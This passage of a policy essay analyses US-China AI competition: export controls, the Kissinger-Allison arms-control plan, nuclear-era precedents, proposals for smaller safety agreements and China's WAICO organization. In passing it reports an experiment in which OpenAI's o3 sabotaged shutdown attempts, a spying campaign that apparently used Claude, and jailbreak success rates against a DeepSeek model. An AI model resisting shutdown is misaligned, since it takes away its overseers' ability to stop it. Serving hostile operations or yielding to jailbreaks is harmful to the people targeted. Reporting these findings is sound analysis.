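Nearly every plan for a lead relies on export controls, because the United States and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips and of the machines that make them. The United States introduced its first sweeping controls in October 2022 and widened them several times. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to sell there under the earlier rules.

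Triolo calls this control an illusion and estimates the cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars. China retaliated with restrictions on rare earths and other minerals that Western manufacturers need. He also argues that the controls have blocked progress on international safety rules, which cannot work without Chinese participation, and have pushed Huawei and others to build a Chinese supply chain sooner. He expected the pressure on Chinese companies to ease as domestic production grew.

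Evidence since Triolo wrote in 2025 partly contradicts him. Huawei remains far behind Nvidia, and the export controls have helped keep China short of compute. But the controls have not produced a matching gap between American and Chinese models, which the case for a lead requires.

The controls may also take too long to work. According to Triolo, some supporters now say a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. If both figures are right, the West will have lost at least half of that hold by the time the advantage appears. A decade would also be too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

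American policy has also been inconsistent. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden-era rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, two days before it would have taken effect. The government later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a highly capable chip, under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

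### The companies and the president in 2026

On June 17, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a version of the entente to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, at a private lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), they called for an American-led coalition to set rules and standards. An unnamed source told the broadcaster CNBC that Amodei wanted to exclude China and have the members cooperate on access to frontier models, trade in chips, and defense against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. By OpenAI's account, its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a milder request for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", and the remarks OpenAI released do not exclude anyone. The companies may have agreed that America should lead without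 agreeing on what to do about China.

The proposal came days after the Trump administration forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most powerful new models, Mythos and Fable, citing national security. European governments already worried that Washington held a "kill switch" over their technology. An entente attracts members by offering them the benefits of AI, and that offer is less attractive if the leading member can suddenly withdraw it. Even so, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a leading role in setting standards.

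President Trump wants a lead for different reasons. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" and treats regulation mainly as an obstacle to winning. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Abiri adds that Trump threatened to withdraw from international AI agreements and pressed allies to deregulate. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump answered that whoever wins AI, wins, although his government agreed to a dialogue on AI with China that month.

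For Amodei and Aschenbrenner, a lead is useful partly because it gives the leader room to slow down. Trump's slogan contains no such plan. The commentator Elliot Leavy defends the slogan on commercial grounds in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). He argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks China is already ahead in the second contest, since people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. He also thinks inspections and release tests would hold back American competitors. This is a reasonable concern about market share, but it does not show that a slowdown would let China dominate anyone, because a country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if Beijing objects. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, goes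 further and argues that neither power can achieve true technological dominance.

### Would China keep a treaty?

The most direct attack on AI arms control comes from a July 13, 2026 article by Dodge and Hochberg. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research institute, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think China favors AI arms control because it expects to cheat. In their view, American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They also argue that because China is behind in both models and chips, it gains whenever an agreement slows everyone else down.

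They cite history to support the charge of cheating. They say that China has enjoyed the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, and that the Soviet Union broke arms control treaties while American institutions made the United States comply. They add that AI is harder to inspect than any weapon, because the same model can write a legal brief and plan a phishing campaign. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of this part of the article and that they edited it. They also point to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign against about thirty targets. Anthropic disclosed the campaign less than four months after China's premier proposed a world organization for AI.

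They therefore want the United States to deny China advanced chips, cloud computing, software and expertise, press its allies to do the same, and develop AI as fast as possible.

The asymmetry in enforcement is a problem for any treaty, and supporters of a treaty need an answer to it. But the history does not show that China would cheat on every agreement. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other powers knew Germany was violating the Versailles treaty and lacked the will to respond, which is a reason to agree on penalties in advance. Rivals spy on each other even while they keep arms control treaties, so spying is weak evidence that China would exceed a limit on training.

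Much depends on what China would gain by cheating. If Beijing believed an uncontrolled superintelligence was likely to ruin China too, it could be in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning it would not benefit from cheating on a partner that kept its word. Dodge and Hochberg say China will join only a framework that gives it a comparative advantage, but they do not consider a limit that would leave both countries safer.

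Their remedy also has problems. They argue that nobody could enforce a treaty because restricted chips reach China through false paperwork in Singapore and Chinese buyers rent American cloud computing. The same leaks would weaken the export controls they recommend, although leaky controls can still do some good. They also report an experiment in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important, but never explain why it is safe to build more powerful ones as quickly as possible.

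### Is China racing?

China is plainly competing to build, sell and use good models. But the case for an urgent American lead also depends on whether the Chinese state is trying, or will soon try, to reach superintelligence first.

The state-owned Bank of China has promised 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) for AI, and Alibaba's chief executive has said that AGI is now the company's primary objective, as Amadori and colleagues note. These are only weak signs that the Chinese government is pursuing superintelligence. A bank can finance chips, robots and factory software without anyone planning to build superintelligence, and the sum is smaller than the $500 billion project that American companies announced in January 2025. Alibaba may be talking about AGI to attract investors and staff, and it does not speak for the Communist Party.

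The evidence that China is not racing is also indirect. Rendall and colleagues infer it from China's public statements and conduct, and add that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun. Chinese companies give away some of their best models, which seems at odds with pursuing a decisive lead. But a company that is three months behind gives away little that the leader lacks, and Dodge and Hochberg see the free models as a way to hurt American companies' profits. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces China's attitude to AI to a history in which technology was meant to save the country from foreign aggression and collapse while the party kept control. It argues that talk of a race obscures how much this attitude differs from the American one.

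Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, studied the origins of the story of an AI race and concluded that it "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Many of them stand to gain from it. OpenAI warned the American government of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri records, and has also used the race to argue against restrictions on training AI with copyrighted work. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Their interest in the claim is a good reason to ask for better evidence, but interested parties are sometimes right. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

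Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur and a fellow at the Asia Society, is more certain. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he dismisses the idea that China would keep going if the United States slowed down, though in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* he accepts that the competition is real. His prediction is untested because the United States has not slowed down.

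Public evidence cannot rule out a secret program or show what Beijing will decide next year. China may also be holding back only because it lacks chips, in which case it would stop holding back once it had enough. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would start racing once its leaders understood what AGI meant, not that it was already racing in 2024, so its current restraint does not refute him.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of an AI race takes hold, and *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that Aschenbrenner's essays help create the danger they describe. A secret Chinese push for superintelligence would need a large share of the country's scarce chips and would be hard to hide. Unless theft or an algorithmic breakthrough made up for the shortage of chips, the United States would probably have time to respond to clear signs of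 a Chinese race, so it does not need to start one first.

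## Kissinger and Allison's plan for AI arms control

Henry Kissinger helped negotiate the first treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, is known for his study of the Cuban missile crisis. Their plan for the United States and China, *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, the month before Kissinger died. They wrote that two years of discussions with technology company leaders had convinced them that governments must act before anyone fully understood the risks. They argued that the two countries had a narrow window in which to agree on guidelines, because no other country could train the most sophisticated models.

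### What the nuclear rivals agreed on

Kissinger and Allison use nuclear history to show that two states can regard each other as deadly enemies and still want some of the same things. They do not present it as a set of steps to copy for AI.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. Allison's 2024 paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, *The National Insecurity of AI*, explained that each would have liked to be the only nuclear power, but preferred being one of two to being one of several. In the 1960s, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. The two superpowers formed a tacit partnership to prevent this, which led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons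 today.

Each superpower also wanted the other's weapons to be under firm control. When the United States invented permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right codes, it had good reason to want Soviet weapons to have them too. Once neither side could attack without suffering a devastating response, both wanted to avoid a crisis that might lead to war. They had already banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1972 they limited missile defenses, so that neither would feel pressed to strike first, and capped their missile launchers, which they later reduced. In 1987 they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles.

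Kissinger and Allison credit this statecraft with 78 years of peace between great powers. Allison's later paper also gives some credit to good fortune. The treaties have since weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus that year. Perry World House doubts that governments can rebuild the old system now that there are three nuclear peers, but thinks they may agree more easily on AI's role in nuclear forces than on most other nuclear or AI questions.

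### The plan nobody tried

American officials made two proposals to prevent a nuclear arms race. Kissinger and Allison treat them almost as one, although Secretary of War Henry Stimson, who made the first, had warned against the kind of plan put forward in the second. In their account, Stimson proposed that the United States share its atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union and Britain. A committee under Dean Acheson turned this idea into a plan for a UN authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

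In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) recommended a direct American offer to Moscow. If the Soviets and the British agreed not to develop or make atomic bombs, the United States would stop too. It would also impound the bombs it had, provided that all three governments promised never to use one unless all of them agreed. France and China could join later, and the United Nations last. Stimson thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a large group of nations. He also thought that if the United States kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb.

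Secretary of State James Byrnes preferred to keep the bomb as leverage. According to the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control*, he went to a conference in London that September expecting the American monopoly to make the Soviets more cooperative. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference achieved little. Truman's cabinet was unenthusiastic about Stimson's plan, and about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets. Truman and Byrnes then chose to negotiate through the United Nations, which let them put off dealing directly with Moscow.

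The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes what came of this. In March 1946 Acheson's committee proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the facilities and materials for making atomic weapons worldwide, so it would depend less on inspecting what others owned. The American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb first and discuss enforcement afterwards, and he refused to give up the veto. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council was enough to stop the plan.

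Some researchers blame the Baruch plan's failure on its design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent, and that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's advantage. But better terms might not have helped. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, says that in August 1945, before Stimson wrote his memorandum, Stalin launched a crash program to build the bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either.

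Stimson's plan might therefore have failed too, but nobody tried it. It is closer than the Baruch plan to what Kissinger and Allison recommend. They think the leading power should approach its main rival directly and bring in other countries later.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Kissinger and Allison see three important differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments developed the bomb, but private companies lead in AI and will give too little weight to the national interest as they compete with one another. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that a rival can count, whereas AI is digital, and outsiders can hardly observe how it develops or who is using it. Nuclear arms control took decades, and AI is moving too fast for such lengthy negotiations. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts then expected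 within five years.

Private ownership of AI companies now looks like less of an obstacle to arms control than it did in 2024. That year, Allison called proposals to nationalize the leading companies "sheer fantasy" and expected the government to have no more success in limiting AI than it had with social media, unless there was a catastrophe. But in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and a government that can do that can probably make its companies obey a treaty.

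A more serious problem is that AI is hard to count. Dodge and Hochberg, in their article for the National Institute for Public Policy, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. They describe it as a general capability, with countries competing over its inputs of compute, chip factories, talent and energy. But most of those inputs are physical. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies to the same criticism that a trained model is intangible but the training process is not. He estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments would therefore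 have plenty to count, although a count of chips would not show what a finished model can do or who has a copy.

Later diplomacy has supported the point about speed. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that when he was President Biden's national security adviser, the two governments took more than a year to agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle hardly any reasonable person would dispute. A treaty that named particular AI models or capabilities could be out of date before anyone signed it.

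### The proposed steps

Kissinger and Allison's plan begins at home and widens gradually:

1. Every company that can train new models, and every group that develops them, would set up a team to study the human and geopolitical effects of its work.
2. The president and Congress would appoint a commission of respected former leaders to propose mandatory safeguards. These should include stress tests for extreme risks before a model's release and continuous assessment of the computing power needed to train models such as GPT-4.
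3. Biden and Xi would hold a private conversation, ideally around a summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Each would explain how he saw the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses of AI, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks.
4. A group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts would advise the two leaders before their next round of talks. It would follow the pattern of Track II diplomacy, in which the participants do not formally represent their governments.
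5. Countries with advanced AI programs would then negotiate an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that countries are not diverting material to weapons.

Kissinger and Allison thought the world would eventually need a "global AI order", because every country would want both to use AI and to be safe from it.

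Kissinger and Allison propose who should talk to whom and in what order, but they do not name a capability that the United States and China should give up, a limit on compute, or a use they should ban. This was reasonable in 2023, when the American government was still working out its own rules, but it makes the plan's success hard to judge. Although Biden and Xi met that November and their governments have held talks on AI since, two governments can take most of the proposed steps without either giving anything up.

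### Does their agency escape their own objection?

Kissinger and Allison reject three bolder proposals: Elon Musk's call for developers to stop for six months, AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global body to control it. They argue that all three repeat nuclear-era proposals that failed because leading states would have had to subordinate their sovereignty. No great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use against it. Even Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons, although the United States had promised to protect them.

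The historical record mostly supports them. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. But Britain and France would have had to go without the bomb while others kept it. A pause that both the United States and China joined would be reciprocal, like the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up most missile defenses because the other did. A government that signs such a treaty remains sovereign and can withdraw, as the United States did in 2002. The objection is stronger against Marcus's global body, which would need power over the states themselves.

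The agency that Kissinger and Allison want could need such power too. The IAEA avoids the problem by treating the strongest states differently. In 2023, 182 states had comprehensive agreements covering all their nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. The IAEA's *Legally bound* explains that the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have no such obligation. They volunteer a list of facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect.

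Kissinger and Allison do not say whether an AI agency would follow this pattern. If it did, it would have full rights of inspection everywhere except in the United States and China, where companies train nearly all frontier models. If it could instead enter any American or Chinese data center without permission, it would be the kind of world regulator that they consider impossible.

The two powers could reconcile inspections with sovereignty by consenting to equal inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked this way, and an AI agency could carry out similar inspections for both sides. But if consent makes inspections compatible with sovereignty, it does the same for a mutual pause. Kissinger and Allison may still be right that neither government would accept a pause, but the obstacle would then be the governments' unwillingness, which arguments or events could change.

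Belfield thinks such an agency could begin modestly, as the IAEA did when its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. In his plan, national AI safety institutes would first agree on how to test models, and the agency would later monitor compliance and try out audits of data centers. Countries would have to follow its rules to import advanced chips, which would be a powerful incentive for most of them. But China might see the plan as another Baruch plan, since it would build on American export controls and grow out of cooperation among American allies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that nuclear models inflate expectations and distract from practical rules for particular sectors.

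### Arms control between unequal rivals

Kissinger and Allison do not ask the United States to give up its lead. In his Aspen paper, Allison reported that the American national security community was "virtually unanimous" that the country must remain the leader in AI, and assumed that Xi had the same ambition for China. He saw no conflict between these ambitions and arms control, because the United States and the Soviet Union had also sought superiority while they negotiated. A supporter of non-dominance would want more, since under this plan either power could still try to dominate the other as long as it avoided the worst dangers.

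One weakness in the comparison with the Cold War is that the United States is still trying to deny China the chips it needs for the most advanced AI. By the time the superpowers worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons, neither could hope to take away the other's arsenal. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), published a month after Kissinger and Allison's article, argued that Washington was unlikely to persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while enforcing export controls aimed at China. Kissinger and Allison do not mention the export controls.

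Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he argues that rivals limited their strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal or when one had concluded that it could not win. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that his country could not afford the arms race. China still thinks it can overtake the United States in AI, so McGuire expects no agreement on AI development until Washington has convinced Beijing that China cannot catch up. This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from strength, and it carries the same risk of a desperate Chinese response.

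McGuire's rule fits treaties that capped the two sides' strength, but it does not rule out every useful agreement. The two sides banned atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States was well ahead, in what Kissinger later called "the period of our superiority". The ban spared both populations from fallout and let both governments keep testing underground. McGuire points out that each had already collected extensive data from earlier tests, so neither gave up much. Unequal rivals can apparently agree on measures that protect both and barely change the balance of power. Most people who have since taken up Kissinger and Allison's idea have looked for such measures.

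### Smaller agreements

Sullivan thinks the nuclear analogy has some merit because it shows that superpowers can manage a dangerous technology together, but he says AI needs more innovative approaches than arms control. Like Kissinger and Allison, he mentions private developers and the difficulty of verification. He adds that the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, while the same AI model can advance medicine and help kill people. The danger from AI could come from hostile states, terrorists, or systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Experts also disagree about whether AI will take decades to spread or produce superintelligence within a few years.

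Not all of these differences make agreement harder. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a terrorist to have a new bioweapon, so this danger gives them something to work on together. Disagreement about the pace of AI is a worse problem, because a government can't easily judge what a concession is worth if it doesn't know what the technology will be able to do. Sullivan recommends sustained talks between senior officials. He values the unofficial discussions among scientists that Kissinger and Allison had great hopes for, but says nothing can replace direct contact between governments. Like Allison, he wants the United States to keep its lead.

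Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, address what the officials should discuss. They blame the failure of the first official dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, on a mismatch between the technical experts sent by the Americans and the diplomats sent by the Chinese, who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. They propose involving researchers who are close to government but outside it, and having the two countries share their methods for testing AI but not the results.

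The two sides could, for example, discuss how to organize a red team, a group that attacks a model's safety controls to find weaknesses, without revealing which attacks worked. They could also compare methods for laboratory studies that use harmless stand-in experiments to measure whether AI helps people make dangerous substances, without revealing how their experts get a model to help. They could discuss content filters and limits on use, but not anything that required access to a model's inner workings.

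The Cold War precedent is the permissive action link. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) found that earlier contacts had helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on nuclear safety, while a lack of them had hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. This is a reason to start talking even if the first meetings produce little. RAND also warns that much AI safety technology is dual use, which makes Knight and Singer's distinction less clear than it sounds. Advice on staffing a red team reveals very little, but an automated method of finding weaknesses in one's own models may also work on a rival's. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Sheehan would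 probably want even an adversary to have it.

A bigger limitation is that many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. Knight and Singer cite American government tests in which standard methods of getting around safety controls drew harmful responses from one DeepSeek model 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American systems. Better filters would help on services that Chinese companies run. But anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filters, so this kind of cooperation would help least with the models that are easiest to misuse.

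Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, asks for even less than Knight and Singer. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its AI safer for its own sake, whatever the other did, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. He would also refuse to loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety. His approach avoids most enforcement problems, because a country has little reason to cheat on a precaution that benefits it anyway. However, it leaves out the precautions that would make a country fall behind in the AI race, which are the ones rivals need an agreement for. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

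Thomas Greminger, the director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), also bases his case on self-interest, but he wants more countries to take part. In the GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he argues that a shared sense of danger may be enough to get rivals to negotiate, since no responsible country wants a catastrophe. He favors the Strategic Foresight Group's proposal for a light compact on extreme risks over heavy regulation. He cites the protection of the ozone layer and recent agreements on cybercrime and the oceans as evidence that countries with very different outlooks can cooperate.

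None of these precedents involved a technology that might let one country dominate the others. Industry could also replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but frontier AI has no obvious substitute. Greminger himself begins with President Trump's remark in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race is probably going to win, period. A government that believes this has a self-interested reason to race, unless it also believes that the race could destroy the winner.

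## China's proposal for an order that no country dominates

In July 2026, the same month as Trump's remark about winning the AI race, China's president, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that no country should dominate AI. The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. China had been working on both the principle and the organization for almost three years. The principle changed little in that time, but China's offers to poorer countries became much more concrete.

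### The 2023 initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road program, through which China builds infrastructure abroad. In this short statement of principles, China asked governments to keep AI under human control, test AI systems and classify them by risk, and protect personal data. It also said that companies selling AI abroad should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs. It called on all states, especially major ones, to be prudent about military AI.

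The sharpest passages are about access. China declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back, technological monopolies, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which is how Chinese diplomats usually refer to sanctions and export controls. Washington had widened its export controls on advanced chips the day before. China had presumably drafted the text earlier, but it was clearly objecting to the American controls, the first of which were already a year old.

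The initiative would give developing countries a larger voice in making the rules, help in catching up, and open-source technology. China also supported talks within the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. But the initiative promised no money and set no dates. It gives outsiders no way to judge whether a country is complying, and it has no threshold of unacceptable risk, no inspectors and no penalties. The following year, China added an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan to help narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, according to *Use AI for global prosperity, not for dominance* (Zhang, 2025), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

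### The 2025 action plan

On July 26, 2025, China released a longer document at that year's Shanghai conference. The state news agency Xinhua published the full text in *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The document describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind".

Most of the plan's thirteen points are about building and using AI. Governments would invest in clean power, networks and data centers, share good data, support open-source communities, and bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and farms. Developing countries would get help with infrastructure and training. A section on safety recommends risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, and sharing information about threats. Existing bodies would agree on technical standards, and the UN would have a central part in governance.

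This program is reasonable for a country that has little AI and wants more, but it is much less relevant to the few companies that might build a superintelligence. China did not propose a cap on computing power, a test that a frontier model must pass before release, or a point at which developers must stop. Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan contains a pause, so any Chinese diplomat who proposed one would be going beyond both.

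Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at the same conference. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and listed a shortage of chips among the obstacles to its development. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own AI Action Plan, in which it also promised to export complete packages of American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Both governments were therefore trying to attract other countries in the same week, the United States to an alliance and China to a new organization, and both had products to sell. According to Zhang, buyers at the Shanghai conference placed more than 300 orders worth about 16.2 billion yuan ($2.24 billion).

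### Xi's speech of July 17, 2026

Xi took the proposal to a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea in November 2025. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the government was preparing to set up the organization. Xi announced its creation at the Shanghai conference that July.

The words "no country should dominate" come from news reports of Xi's speech, such as Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI*. In the line the newspaper quotes directly, Xi compared the development of AI to music and wanted "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country playing solo. The difference matters if anyone wants to hold China to the statement, because an orchestra has a conductor and most of its members play what others have chosen. A country could lead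 the world in AI by a wide margin and set most of the standards, and still truthfully say that it was not playing solo.

Xi also criticized the overuse of national security arguments in AI and attempts to put one country's security above that of others. He did not mean that security never justifies restricting technology, since China restricts it on those grounds too. It cited national security when it restricted rare earth exports in 2025, and that summer its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed security risks in the H20 chip. Applying Xi's criticism fairly would require a way to tell overuse from legitimate use. For example, governments could agree that a restriction is justified only if they can name a specific military danger and the restriction does little harm to civilian trade. Some American and some Chinese controls would probably fail that test.

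On safety, Xi wanted governments to regulate and monitor AI, set up early warnings of danger and prepare for emergencies, and he said people must keep control of AI. Early warning is the most promising of these ideas for cooperation between rivals. A government that learns that an AI system has escaped its developer's control, or has helped someone make a pathogen, can warn others without revealing how to build the system. But to do so it has to admit an embarrassing failure quickly, and in the reported parts of the speech Xi did not explain what would oblige a government to do that.

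WAICO was his offer to developing countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called it a major move to answer the call of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. CGTN (2026), the state's international broadcaster, also presents it as a response to these countries' demand to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide".

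### What WAICO can do

The founding agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization, not a UN agency, although its members agree to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), summarizes WAICO's aim as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair direction.

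The most informative official account is a Chinese-language Xinhua report by Sun and Zhou (2026), *WAICO to focus on three areas of work*. WAICO's first priority is to build capacity through training, technical cooperation, joint research and policy exchanges, so that developing countries benefit equally from AI. The second is to connect countries that have technology with countries that want it, encourage shared open-source projects, and promote "AI Plus" schemes suited to each member. "AI Plus" is also the name of China's domestic program for spreading AI through its economy. The third is to support the UN and help build what China calls a fair and reasonable system of governance.

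The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a group of mostly post-Soviet states, describes WAICO's main functions in more technical terms. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists them as harmonizing technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI.

Kissinger and Allison wanted an agency modeled on the IAEA, but WAICO's published priorities include no inspections, no limits on training and no penalties, so they don't amount to arms control. Sun and Zhou report that membership will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but the sentence seems meant to reassure countries that joining would restrict them little. That makes it easier to recruit members, but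 it also means that they have promised little.

Who controls the organization is harder to say. The agreement covers its structure, decision-making procedures and membership, according to Sun and Zhou, but they do not describe its organs or explain how members vote, and they do not mention how WAICO will raise money. They do report that members will act on the principles of sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation. Those principles are compatible with at least three arrangements, which would give China very different amounts of power:

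- If each member had one vote and a majority could decide, the others could outvote China, although China might still get its way if it paid most of the bills.
- If decisions required consensus, China could block anything it disliked, and so could Laos.
- If votes depended on financial contributions, China could dominate the organization on its own.

China used the third method earlier, in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016. China holds roughly 26 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 75 percent, so China alone can block them. Weighted votes are normal for a bank, and the United States has had a similar veto in the International Monetary Fund for decades. But weighted votes would be harder to defend in an organization meant to prevent any one country from dominating.

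The treaty establishing WAICO had also almost certainly not entered into force by November 9, because only China had ratified it. Signing a treaty of this kind usually expresses an intention to join, and the treaty enters into force only when enough signatories have ratified it. China's National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026) approved ratification on November 6. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and would keep working to bring the organization into operation, according to Xinhua's *Foreign Ministry welcomes more countries to join WAICO* (Cao and Sun, 2026).

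*Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), in the state newspaper Economic Daily, cited China's ratification in under four months as proof of its sincerity. Ratifying quickly was easy for China, which had proposed the organization, would host it, and had no opposition parties to persuade. The number of other members that ratify in 2027 will be a better measure of how much they want it. They aren't late yet, since the infrastructure bank's founding agreement took about six months to come into force, even though a great deal of money would become available once it did.

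### Who joined and who stayed out

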